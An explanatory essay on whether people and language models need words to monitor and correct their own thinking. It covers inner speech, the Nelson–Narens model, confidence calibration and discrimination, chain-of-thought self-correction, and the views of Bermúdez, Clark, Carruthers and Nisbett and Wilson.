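# Language and metacognition: whether people and language models need words to monitor and redirect their own thinking

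## Metacognition, inner speech and model reasoning text: what is being asked

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. Monitoring means assessing how well one's thinking, remembering or deciding is going. Control means changing what one does in response to that assessment, for example by checking, stopping, asking for help or starting again. People often do both while talking to themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write long stretches of text before they answer, and parts of that text look much like a person noticing and correcting a mistake. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether the words are necessary for the correction, merely help, or are a by-product of monitoring that goes on without them.

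Mental arithmetic can illustrate the problem. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 works out that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68. She forgets to carry the hundred when she adds them and gets 308. She thinks "that can't be right", adds again and gets 408.

She doubted the total, said some words to herself and changed course, but these three things can happen separately. Doubt can be a feeling. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists feelings of error, of confusion and of being wrong among the metacognitive feelings, which are felt signals about how a mental task is going. She could have had such a feeling and added again without saying a word to herself. She could also have said the words out of habit, without doubting the total, or doubted the total and kept it because she was tired.

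Even when all the parts are present, an observer can't tell from the behaviour which caused which. The doubt may have caused both the words and the second attempt, in which case the words only reported the doubt. Or the words may have turned a vague unease into a definite judgement about the sum, and that judgement led her to try again.

She probably also used words to remember 340 while she worked out 17 times 4, since people often keep a number in mind by repeating it silently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives the example of carrying and borrowing in mental arithmetic. Stopping her from talking to herself might therefore ruin her arithmetic without affecting her ability to notice mistakes, so any experiment that blocks inner speech has to distinguish between these two effects.

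### The two-level model

Much of the research on metacognition uses a framework that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out in *Metamemory* (1990). It divides cognition into an object level, where the remembering or calculating happens, and a meta-level, which contains a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow from the meta-level to the object level, and it can start, continue or end an action. In the multiplication, the addition happens at the object level. Something like "the total is smaller than one of its parts" passes to the meta-level, and something like "add again" passes back.

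The meta-level has a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. The system needs both monitoring and control, because control alone returns no information about the object level and monitoring alone cannot change it.

Nothing in this framework requires words. The upward signal could be a sentence, a feeling or a pattern of firing in some group of neurons. Experiments rely on words because the main way to find out what a person's monitoring has produced is to ask. Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions deserve study. They try to explain people's reports rather than accept them as accurate records of what went on inside.

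They also insist that inaccurate monitoring can still steer behaviour. In one experiment they describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled 49% of the items. The students' sense of having learned the material was badly wrong, yet they relied on it to decide when to stop studying. A verbal self-assessment may likewise be wrong and still affect what a person does next. Moreover, a verbal report of doubt is poor evidence that the doubt itself took verbal form.

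### Four things "language is necessary" can mean

People who say that metacognition needs language may be making any of four claims, and evidence against one often does not count against the others.

The boldest claim is that words must be in use at the moment of monitoring. If so, the woman could not have doubted 308 without putting the doubt into words at that moment. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, calls this role for language synchronic. Langland-Hassan, Gauker and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech*, use the term "occurrent" language use for actively producing or processing words, as opposed to the lasting changes that learning a language makes in the mind. The claim would be false if someone could monitor their thinking well while unable to produce or process words.

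A developmental claim is that people must have learned a language to be able to monitor their own thinking, whether or not they use language when they do it. Carruthers calls this role of language diachronic. He points out that nobody could acquire the concept of an electron without language, but that this does not mean an adult who thinks about electrons does so in words. Similarly, a child might need years of conversation to learn what guessing and being sure are, and afterwards monitor her own thinking without words.

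Carruthers describes a man, studied by Rosemary Varley, who had severe aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. He could neither produce nor understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief". He still drove, managed the family finances and passed tests that required him to work out what another person falsely believed. Carruthers concludes that much adult thinking survives the loss of language once language has played its part in development. The case counts against the claim that people need language while they are thinking, though the tests Carruthers lists did not measure how well the man judged his own performance. It does not show whether people need language to develop these abilities, because he had spoken normally for years. People who never had a language, or who learned one late, are more informative on that question.

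A narrower claim is that words are necessary only for reflective metacognition, which means deliberately examining a particular thought or inference and judging whether it is sound. Working out "I got 308 because I dropped the carry" would qualify, but just feeling that 308 is off would not. The best-known defence is José Luis Bermúdez's argument that a thought can become the object of another thought only when it takes the form of a sentence. Someone who holds this view can accept that animals and infants feel uncertain.

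Finally, words may be helpful but replaceable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this view of planning, switching between tasks and holding back impulses, where the evidence suggests that inner speech helps but isn't essential. This view denies that words are necessary, but usefulness and necessity are easy to confuse in practice. If people monitor their thinking worse when they cannot talk to themselves, inner speech could be either necessary or merely useful. To show that it is necessary, an experimenter would have to show that nothing else, including a mental picture, a feeling or a mark on paper, could take its place.

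### Inner speech, language and thought

Inner speech is the silent use of a natural language, as when people talk to themselves in their heads. People also use language in other ways, such as following a friend's story, and they can do this without saying anything to themselves. Signers have a full language and may talk to themselves in it without an inner voice in the usual sense. But almost all the research concerns inner speech with some link to sound, so very little of it applies to signers.

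Studies of patients need to distinguish inner speech from language as a whole. Langland-Hassan and colleagues recruited people with types of aphasia that damage speech production but leave comprehension relatively strong. To test inner speech, they showed participants pairs of pictures and asked them to indicate, without speaking, whether the names rhymed, as "box" and "socks" do. Failing this test shows some trouble producing or comparing words silently, but it does not show that the person has lost language. Outward speech is not a reliable measure of inner speech, because some people with aphasia speak badly but keep much of their inner speech.

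Healthy people also differ in how much inner speech they report. Carruthers cites work by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, whose participants wore headphones and noted what was in their minds whenever a random bleep sounded. They reported inner speech at between 7% and 80% of the bleeps. The samples were small, and people may well misdescribe their own experience. According to the entry on inner speech in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some people probably have none, but it is doubtful that current methods can identify them.

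Inner speech is also distinct from thought, since people can think with images. In Carruthers's example, most people asked what shape the capital letter A encloses will picture the letter and see a triangle. When words do accompany a thought, philosophers disagree about how the two are connected. Some hold that inner speech expresses thoughts already formed in another medium, so that saying "that can't be right" inwardly expresses a judgement the person has already made. Others hold that inner speech assists thinking, for instance by directing attention. Still others hold that some inner speech is itself thinking, so that saying the sentence inwardly is making the judgement.

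*Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) distinguishes an expanded form of inner speech, which keeps much of the sound and back-and-forth of conversation, from a condensed form, which loses most of its grammar and sound and keeps little more than the meaning. A condensed "no" could serve the same purpose as the whole sentence about 308, but researchers who look only for full sentences would miss it.

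### Scoring self-monitoring

Testing any of these claims requires a score for how well someone monitors their own thinking. Researchers usually collect a confidence rating with each answer, then assess two properties of the ratings. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Discrimination, which many papers call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

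Suppose Ana and Ben take the same ten-question quiz and give identical answers, six right and four wrong. They differ only in how sure they say they are.

| Question | Answer | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | wrong | 85% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 85% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 85% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 95% | 60% |
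| 8 | wrong | 85% | 60% |
| 9 | right | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 85% | 60% |

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a common measure of discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Ana rated the right answer higher in 20 of them. The other four pairs involve question 6 and are ties, which count as half each. Her score is (20 + 2) / 24, or about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All of Ben's pairs are ties, so he scores 0.5.

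Calibration puts them in the opposite order. Ana gave 95% to five answers and got all five right, so she was 5 points too low. She gave 85% to another five and got only one of them right, which is 20%, so she was 65 points too high. Her average gap is 35 points. A variant in Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, squares the gaps so that large ones weigh more:

C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(fⱼ − cⱼ)²

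Here N is the number of answers, Nⱼ is the number given confidence level fⱼ, and cⱼ is the share of those that were right. For Ana this comes to (5 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.65²) / 10, or about 0.21. Ben said 60% every time and was right 60% of the time, so his calibration error is zero on either formula.

Ana's ratings are much more useful for correcting mistakes. If she rechecks every answer she rated below 90%, she finds all four errors and rechecks only one correct answer. Ben's ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show him which answers are wrong. Ana's ratings would still mislead anyone who took them at face value, and they would mislead Ana herself if she rechecked only the answers she felt less than 50% sure of.

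This matters for the question about words because a person who states their confidence as a number must also map an internal signal onto a public scale. Fleming and Lau note that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how people learn that mapping. People can also choose to use the high or low end of a scale, which is why *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* keeps a person's overall level of confidence separate from metacognitive ability. Poor calibration is therefore weak evidence of poor monitoring, since the person may have a good signal but map it badly onto the scale.

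Discrimination can also mislead, because it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Someone who guesses at random cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. For two-choice tasks, researchers often correct for this with the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well the person tells the two kinds of item apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflected all the evidence available for the decision, and 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to three language models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and every ratio fell between 0.5 and 1.

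### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The text the model writes before its final answer is called the chain of thought. A reflective passage is a part of the chain of thought that questions, checks or revises what the model has already written.

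Most current models are stacks of layers. At each position in the text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These can reflect the topic, the grammar or what is likely to come next, as well as which token is at that position. A mechanism called attention lets a layer working on the newest position use activations from earlier positions, which the software keeps in memory. So when a model produces its fortieth token, it can use the stored activations from the previous 39 positions as well as the 39 visible tokens.

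This is limited because information moves only up through the layers within one run. What the top layer computes at one position can reach later positions only through the token that the software picks. Later positions can still use results from lower layers directly.

Suppose a model writes "340 + 68 = 308", then "Wait, that can't be right", and then the correct total. As with the person, detecting the error, expressing doubt and correcting the total can be considered separately. The activations at "308" may already differ from those that follow a correct sum, and that difference may influence later tokens whether or not the model writes "wait". Or the word itself may lead to the correction, because a correction is a likely continuation once "wait" is in the text. The word may also have no effect on the correction, and the model could be reproducing a habit from its training text, in which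 people often say "wait".

Researchers can test these possibilities more directly in a model than in a person, whose inner speech they can't edit as precisely. They can delete the "wait", insert one where nothing has gone wrong, or change the activations and leave the text as it was. They can also measure a model's confidence without asking about it. Steyvers and Peters distinguish asking a model how sure it is from reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

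However, not all the claims about necessity carry over to language models. There is no point in asking whether a model could monitor itself without ever having learned language, since it was built from language. If a model corrected an error without writing a reflective passage, that would show that written words of doubt were unnecessary, but not that language was, because the model still processes language at every step. A similar difficulty arises with a person who understands speech but struggles to produce it inwardly.

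### Strict and lenient definitions

Researchers disagree about whether wordless self-correction counts as metacognition. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers describes a lenient sense, in which a process is metacognitive if it monitors and controls other cognitive processes, and a strict sense, in which it must also represent one's own mental states as mental states. In the strict sense, the thought "I am unsure of this total" would count as metacognitive because it is about the thinker's own uncertainty, but "this total is wrong" would not, because it is only about a sum.

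Carruthers illustrates the gap with memory tests that an animal may take or decline. A human participant might say that she took the test whenever she could recall what had been on the screen, which explains her choices in terms of her own remembering. But the strategy she used could be a rule that doesn't mention memory, such as "take the test only if this picture was on the screen, otherwise decline", with a memory image supplying the picture.

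Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, take a position in between. They count control as metacognitive when it uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, but not when it responds only to goals or rewards. In their example, the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line, while the spread of the rates indicates how far the neurons agree and so how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses that spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, the control is metacognitive, even though it requires no concept of perception or belief.

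Critics of the lenient definition of metacognition ask why keeping one's balance should not count, since it also involves monitoring and adjustment. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defenders reply that metacognition assesses the quality of information in activities such as remembering and problem-solving, and that metacognitive feelings are conscious. This reply is reasonable for people but harder to apply to language models, because nobody knows whether they have such feelings.

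The strict definition can settle the question about language before anyone runs an experiment. It requires concepts such as belief, memory and doubt. If children acquire those concepts mainly through conversation, then metacognition needs language almost by definition, and a monkey that declines a hard question could never be a counterexample. Under the lenient definition, that monkey already shows metacognition without words. An error signal in a language model's activations also meets the lenient definition if it changes what the model does next. To meet the strict one, there must be evidence that the signal represents the model's own state and not just the sum it is working on.

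## The view that reflecting on one's own thoughts requires sentences

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that reflective metacognition, in which people examine their own reasoning, requires sentences. His argument builds on a proposal by another philosopher, Andy Clark, who makes the weaker claim that sentences are an unusually good way to do this.

A hospital visitor knows that all the nurses on a ward wear blue badges. He sees a woman with a blue badge and concludes that she is a nurse. Then he notices that he has treated "all nurses wear blue badges" as if it meant "everyone with a blue badge is a nurse", although the second does not follow from the first. His reasoning would be bad even if the woman were a nurse, so he can't find the fault by learning more about her. He has to consider how his own thoughts relate to each other.

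### Clark's proposal

In a 1998 chapter, *Magic words*, Clark argued that people "freeze" a thought when they put it into a sentence. The sentence stays the same when the setting changes and is not tied to any particular sense, so the thinker can return to it, look at it from several angles and criticise it. In a later book, *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark added that the thinker needs no thoughts about thoughts to get started. She says or writes the sentence for some ordinary reason and can then attend to it. Otherwise the proposal would be circular, because people would have to reflect on a thought before they could make it available for reflection.

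Clark (2005), in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, explains why thoughts might need to be held in a fixed form. He thinks the brain stores information somewhat as artificial neural networks do, so new information alters related memories and recent context affects what a person recalls. This flexibility is useful, but it makes it hard to return to exactly the same idea, which a person must do to criticize it. For example, someone may have only a loose association between nurses and blue badges, which works equally well in both directions, whereas the sentence "all nurses wear blue badges" has a fixed order.

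Clark's example is a chess player who keeps losing because she brings her queen out too early. The habit results from many smaller preferences, not from a rule she follows. Once she notices the pattern, or someone points it out, the sentence "don't get your queen out early" comes to mind whenever she reaches for the piece. With practice she learns to play differently and no longer needs the sentence. The example makes it plausible that a sentence helps control a habit, but a vivid picture of her last defeat might also have stopped her.

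He also cites an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen in which chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic shape with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. Only chimpanzees with this training could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. The researchers suggest that the animals recalled the shape for each pair and compared the shapes, which is easier. If so, a symbol can turn an abstract relation into something an animal can compare. But a plastic shape has no grammar, which suggests that a mental object can help thinking without being a sentence. The task also involved comparing pairs of physical objects, so it did not test whether chimpanzees can reflect on their own thoughts.

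### Bermúdez's argument

Bermúdez thinks that Clark is right but has left something out. As Bernués and Jorba, in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*, explain, he wants to show that only creatures with language can reflect on their thoughts, and Clark shows only that people use language to do it. Bermúdez calls thinking about thoughts "intentional ascent" and thinking about words "semantic ascent", and he claims that the first requires the second. He defended this in his 2003 book *Thinking without Words* and gave a more detailed argument in 2018, which runs roughly as follows:

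1. Evaluating one's own reasoning is a conscious act that takes a thought as its object.
2. The thinker must therefore have that thought in mind in some form that is open to consciousness.
3. This form must be either like language or like an image.
4. It must reveal the thought's structure, meaning how its parts fit together.
5. Sentences reveal this structure and images do not.
6. The sentences could belong to a natural language or to a "language of thought", an unconscious mental code in which some philosophers believe that thinking takes place. But nobody can consciously inspect sentences in such a code.

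It follows that the thinker must use a sentence of a natural language, such as English.

To see his mistake, the visitor has to hold in mind both "all nurses wear blue badges" and "everyone with a blue badge is a nurse", and notice that they combine the same parts in a different order. Putting the two thoughts into sentences makes this difference plain. A mental picture of some nurses with blue badges won't help, because it fits both thoughts. An unconscious process in his brain might register the difference, but then he would not be consciously evaluating his reasoning.

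According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez holds that the underlying thinking goes on in the unconscious code, and that people examine it through the sentences that might express it. He therefore does not claim that all thoughts are sentences of English. He accepts that someone may reflect on a thought by saying it aloud, writing it down or picturing it in writing, as well as by saying it silently.

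### Can images and maps show what follows from what?

The claim that images cannot reveal logical structure is open to doubt. Suppose the visitor draws a small circle for the nurses inside a larger circle for everyone with a blue badge. Anyone in the part of the larger circle outside the smaller one has a blue badge but is not a nurse. The drawing seems to show directly why the inference from having a blue badge to being a nurse fails.

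Bermúdez could reply that the drawing is about nurses and badges, not thoughts. To criticize his own reasoning with it, the visitor has to see that his first thought is true of the drawing and his second is false of it, so he must still have both thoughts in mind somehow. This is a fair reply, but it gives sentences a smaller role than the original argument did. The visitor now sees the logical relation in the drawing, and the sentences only identify the thoughts it applies to.

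Bernués and Jorba give the example of someone who knows that Jan is taller than Júlia and that Júlia is taller than Mia. That person can picture the three in a row and see that Jan is taller than Mia. This reasoning uses images, but it is about people's heights, and Bermúdez agrees that creatures without language can reason about the world. He calls some of this ability "proto-logic". An animal might rule out one hiding place and go to the other without thinking about the word "or" or about whether its inference is valid.

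Maps are a harder case, because a map has separate symbols that people can rearrange like words. Bermúdez argues that someone has to interpret a map before it expresses a definite thought. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente, in *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, object that the same is true of inner speech, which often consists of fragments such as "the meeting!". If interpretation can turn a fragment into a complete thought, perhaps it can do the same for a map.

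Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, does not discuss maps but explains what he means by structure. Someone who can think that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant must also be able to think other things about the church and apply "to the left of" to other objects. Unlike a picture of the street, a sentence has a separate word or phrase for each of these abilities. This argument works well against pictures. A better argument against maps would be that an ordinary map cannot express "all", "if" or "not", which the badge inference depends on. That argument does not work against the circles, because they can express "all".

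### Must the thinker be conscious of the whole sentence?

Few people in the visitor's position would recite two complete sentences to themselves. They would more likely think "no, wrong way round". Bernués and Jorba use such fragments to pose a dilemma. If an unconscious process supplies the rest of the meaning, a fragment works as well as a full sentence, and it is unclear why the words need to display any structure. If the words themselves must display the structure, formal logic would do it better than English, but hardly anyone talks to themselves in formal logic.

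Bermúdez answers both parts. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that unconscious processes determine what a piece of inner speech means. But he thinks they do so before it becomes conscious, so people experience their inner speech as already meaningful. Its separate role is to make the thought available for reflection. On formal logic, he points out that medieval logicians could explain in Latin the difference between every farmer beating the same donkey and every farmer beating some donkey or other. Anyone putting a thought into formal logic also has to start with an ordinary sentence.

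The reply about logic is convincing, but the reply about fragments is less so. If "wrong way round" comes to mind with its full meaning, the visitor is conscious of a structured thought that his words do not show. Bermúdez is not convinced that fragments play much part in this kind of reflection, but that is an empirical claim about what people say to themselves when they check an argument, and he offers it as an impression, not a finding.

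The third premise, that conscious thoughts must resemble either language or images, conflicts with reports from some of the participants in Russell Hurlburt's experience-sampling studies, who describe definite thoughts with no words or images. Bernués and Jorba argue that such a person can refer to "this thought" and so reflect on it without a sentence. But referring to a thought is easier than evaluating it. For example, people can wonder what they were thinking a minute ago when they have forgotten what it was. Hurlburt's participants also use language when they describe a wordless thought in detail to an interviewer. If the reports are accurate, they show a gap in Bermúdez's argument, but they are not clear examples of someone evaluating a thought without sentences.

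Bermúdez also limits his claim to conscious reflection, leaving open whether people ever evaluate thoughts unconsciously. Someone whose brain detected the faulty inference but who only felt uneasy about it would not be a counterexample.

### Experiments on reflection without inner speech

Bernués and Jorba think that experiments have refuted Bermúdez. In one, by Evans and Brooks (1981), people judged whether conclusions followed logically while repeatedly counting aloud, which makes inner speech hard to use. They did no worse than a control group and answered faster. Judging whether a conclusion follows is the kind of evaluation Bermúdez means. However, the experimenters presented each argument in sentences, and Bermúdez accepts that people can reflect on sentences they read or hear. The result is therefore better evidence against a need for inner speech than against a need for language.

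Bernués and Jorba also cite a study by Langenhoff and colleagues (2024), which asked children aged four to six how sure they were about which toys belonged to a made-up category. The children became less sure when an expert disagreed with them. Since many psychologists think inner speech develops at about six or seven, Bernués and Jorba infer that the children reflected without it. But these children could already speak, and they may have talked to themselves aloud, as Bernués and Jorba acknowledge. An expert's disagreement can also make a child less sure without her examining how well her own evidence supports her belief.

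For each kind of reflection that Bermúdez thinks needs language, he believes there is a similar but simpler ability that doesn't. His reply to such findings is that the experiments may have measured the simpler ability. He may be right, but he needs to specify in advance what a subject without language would have to do to prove him wrong. Otherwise he could attribute any success to the simpler ability.

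### How can inner speech have both sound and meaning?

So far both sides have assumed that people can have meaningful English sentences in their heads. In *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, Langland-Hassan argues that nobody has explained how an episode of inner speech could have both a sound and a meaning in the way Clark, Bermúdez and others require.

He begins with evidence that inner speech represents the sounds of words. It helps people judge silently whether words rhyme, and sound also affects memory even when the task doesn't ask about it. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Baddeley, people correctly recalled lists of similar-sounding words such as "man, cat, cap, map, can" only about 10% of the time, compared with about 80% for lists of different-sounding words such as "pit, day, cow, pen, sup".

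To help the visitor, though, his inner sentence also has to mean that all nurses wear blue badges, and only convention connects a sentence's sound to its meaning. A thought about the sound should help him judge what rhymes with "nurses", while a thought about nurses should help him guess who works on the ward. Langland-Hassan doubts that a single brain state could play both roles. He considers the case of seeing a brown dog, where the brain combines the colour with the kind of animal. That works because the same thing is both brown and a dog, whereas the thing that has the sound of "dog" is a word and not an animal.

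He thinks it more workable to suppose that two mental states occur together, one representing the sound of the English sentence and the other carrying its meaning. This would be a serious problem for Bermúdez, because nobody can tell from the sound alone what follows from what. The state that carries the meaning might not be in English, and could even be in the unconscious code that Bermúdez says nobody can inspect. The visitor would then seem to hear English in his head while judging a thought that took some other form.

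Carruthers, who believes that people learn what they think partly by interpreting their own inner speech, argues that the sound and meaning of inner speech belong to a single mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his comparison with vision, in which the brain works out an object's colour, shape and kind separately and then collects them in one "object file". He suggests that the brain similarly produces the sound of a sentence, interprets it, and stores the sound and meaning in one "event file", which then becomes conscious as a whole.

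Langland-Hassan objects that such accounts make the thought about the wrong thing. The visitor would be thinking that an utterance has a certain sound and means that all nurses wear blue badges, which is a thought about an utterance, not about nurses. This is a strong objection to anyone who believes that the inner sentence is itself the thought about nurses. It seems weaker against Bermúdez, because someone checking an inference may need to represent what a sentence means. Carruthers's account has a different drawback for Bermúdez. It holds that the meaning in the file is in the mental code, so English would help to make the thought conscious without revealing its structure.

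Bermúdez says that inner speech has a sound but does not represent one, just as the printed word "nurse" has a shape but represents a person with a certain job, not that shape. He denies that people's ability to find rhymes with inner speech shows that it represents sounds, but then he has to explain how they do it. Langland-Hassan points out that readers can tell which of two printed words is longer because they can see the page. Nobody sees or hears their own brain states, so if inner speech does not represent sounds, it is hard to say how people find out which words rhyme.

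The philosopher Wade Munroe proposes that a single mental state can attribute a sound, a meaning and a likelihood of being true to the same utterance. This avoids confusing a word with the thing it names, since an utterance can have all of these properties. But the state is still about an utterance, so Langland-Hassan's complaint about Carruthers applies to Munroe's proposal too. Munroe also argues that an inner sentence works as a judgement only when a feeling of rightness, or at least of sufficient certainty, accompanies it. If he is right, putting a thought into words does not settle whether to accept it, and a feeling that need not be in words plays a large part in that decision.

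Langland-Hassan's objection implies that someone who seems to hear English while checking an argument cannot conclude from this experience that the thought being checked is in English. Inner speech may still play a part in reflection. People use it both to find rhymes and to follow arguments, so the brain must connect sound and meaning somehow, even if we lack an explanation of how.

### What would follow if the argument succeeded

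If Bermúdez is right, nobody can consciously evaluate how one thought supports another without using a sentence at the time, whether silent, spoken or written. The claim covers only reflective metacognition, and Bermúdez thinks that intentional ascent is much less common than most people suppose. The visitor might feel uneasy about his conclusion and ask the woman what her job is, without working out what was wrong with his reasoning. Having the right sentences would not guarantee a correction either, because he could repeat both to himself and still believe that the second follows from the first.

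Bermúdez's argument covers only some doubts about perceptions and memories. He includes judgements about how well a perception supports a belief among those that need language. Suppose the visitor only glimpsed the badge and decides that a glimpse is poor evidence for the belief that it was blue. The visitor is evaluating the support for a belief, so the argument applies. But if he is simply unsure what colour he saw and looks again, he is doubting a visual experience. Bermúdez requires sentences because thoughts have a logical structure that the thinker needs to see. That gives no reason to think that people need a sentence to doubt what they saw, or to walk back and check a door they can't remember locking.

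Bermúdez also accepts that animals may be able to represent what another animal sees, as long as this does not involve attributing beliefs to it. If so, an animal could presumably also represent whether it had seen something itself.

A weaker version of the argument, which Bernués and Jorba credit to the philosopher Zoe Drayson, holds that people need sentences to justify an inference but not to judge it. Bernués and Jorba find no support for this reading in the 2018 argument, and they also doubt that justification always needs sentences. The weaker claim would be easier to defend, but it would mean that the visitor could notice his mistake without words and would need them only to explain it.

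## The view that people infer their thoughts from their inner speech

Bermúdez thinks people need inner speech to examine their thoughts, while other theorists think people often need it to find out what their thoughts are. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we often learn what we are thinking by eavesdropping on our "own silent monologues". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those who follow him inferentialists, because they hold that people infer their thoughts from what they hear themselves say.

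If they are right, the woman who multiplied 17 by 24 and got 308 may not have known that she doubted the total until she heard "that can't be right" in her head.

The linguist Ray Jackendoff believes that thought itself is always unconscious. In his recent work, he divides what people ordinarily call a conscious thought into three parts: a "pronunciation" of the thought, a feeling that the pronunciation means something, and the meaning itself. Only the pronunciation and the feeling are conscious. Jackendoff admits that this is counterintuitive. It seems to imply, for example, that "I'll meet her at the bank" feels the same whether the thinker means a riverbank or a financial bank, apart from any mental images that come with the words.

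### Carruthers's theory

Peter Carruthers has worked out the most detailed version of the view. He once held that some thinking takes place in inner speech itself, but he later gave that up. The theory that Carruthers (2011) defends, which he calls the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, would describe the woman's doubt roughly as follows:

1. Her brain judges that 308 is wrong. Like nearly all judgements, decisions and beliefs, this one is unconscious.
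2. The judgement may produce something she can sense, such as a sentence in inner speech or a mental picture.
3. When she attends to the sentence, it becomes available to many systems in her brain at once. One of them is the "mindreading" system, which people also use to work out what others are thinking. This system receives only sensory information, so it has no access to the judgement itself.
4. The mindreading system interprets the sentence in the light of the situation, as it would interpret a remark by someone else, and concludes that she doubts the total.

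On this theory, people know their own minds the way they know other people's. They just have more evidence about their own, because nobody else can hear their inner speech or see their mental pictures. Their inferences can also be wrong. If the woman mutters "that can't be right" after every sum, her mindreading system might wrongly infer that she has doubts.

Carruthers has an explanation for why people rarely feel that they are guessing at their own thoughts. When someone else's remark is ambiguous, or when misunderstanding it would have serious consequences, the mindreading system makes the listener slow down, and she notices herself wondering what the speaker meant. But he thinks the system also contains a rule that anyone who believes she is in a certain mental state really is in it. When she applies the rule to herself, her first interpretation looks certain, so she doesn't check it.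 Carruthers infers this rule from what would make a mindreading system efficient, and has not observed it directly. Still, if the explanation is even possible, people's feeling that they have direct access to their thoughts is poor evidence that they do.

On this theory, the woman could have corrected the sum without first interpreting herself, because her unconscious judgement might have led her straight back to it. Carruthers gives a similar explanation of how animals can decline hard questions without thinking about their own minds. But she needs to interpret herself to know that she doubted the total, and to do anything that depends on knowing this, such as warning a colleague not to rely on her figures.

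### Why words matter most for abstract thoughts

Inner speech is only one of the mindreading system's sources of evidence. If someone pictures a mug in a kitchen cupboard, the picture is a good sign that she is thinking about where the mug is. Pictures are much less useful for identifying a thought such as "philosophy is a challenging subject", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia. An image of a student frowning over a book would fit that thought, but also "that student is tired" and "I ought to read more". A sentence in inner speech rules out most of these alternatives.

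In Carruthers's theory, words are therefore important evidence of what a person is thinking, but they aren't necessary. The woman could see herself rechecking the sum and conclude that she doubted it. His theory suggests that someone who lost their inner speech would have more trouble knowing their abstract thoughts than knowing what they were picturing or trying to do.

Sentences can be ambiguous too. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique give the example "Jane's cup is full". The cup might belong to Jane or just be the one she is using, and it might be full of tea or of coins. The thinker normally knows which she means, so it is hard to see how she could have learned this from the words. Carruthers can reply that context settles the meaning, as it does in conversation. This is plausible if there is a cup of tea on the table, but less so if the thinker has her mind on something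 far from her surroundings, when her earlier images and inner speech may be all the context she has.

A reply published with Carruthers's essay raises the question of how anyone could have learned that saying "university fees should not be raised" inwardly is a sign of believing it. To check, people would have to compare their inner sentences with their beliefs, which would require some other way of knowing those beliefs. Carruthers could answer that people learn the connection by comparing what others say with what they do, and then apply it to themselves. However, people also use inner speech to rehearse conversations and try out ideas they don't accept, so it may be a less reliable sign of belief than sincere speech.

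Some critics think the theory makes people's knowledge of their own thoughts too indirect. Johannes Roessler compares knowing what one is thinking to knowing what one is doing. Someone stirring soup doesn't have to watch her hand to know she is stirring. The comparison works well for deliberate thinking, such as planning a journey, but less well for doubts that come to mind uninvited, because people don't set out to have them.

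The philosopher Alex Byrne accepts that people infer what they are thinking, but denies that this makes them unreliable. He proposes that they follow a simple rule: if the inner voice speaks about something, believe that you are thinking about it. The rule would rarely produce a false belief. But by following it, the woman would learn only that she was thinking about the total, and to monitor her own reasoning she also needs to know whether she accepts that total.

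### Mistakes about the causes of choices

Evidence that people misdescribe their own minds long predates Carruthers. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noted that when people are asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, they usually say that it just came to them, yet they readily explain why they like someone or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson argued that such explanations come from general beliefs about what causes what rather than from observing one's own thinking.

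In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are sometimes right about why they did something. They expect this when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An observer who knew the circumstances could often give the same explanation, so a correct answer does not show that the person looked inside her own mind.

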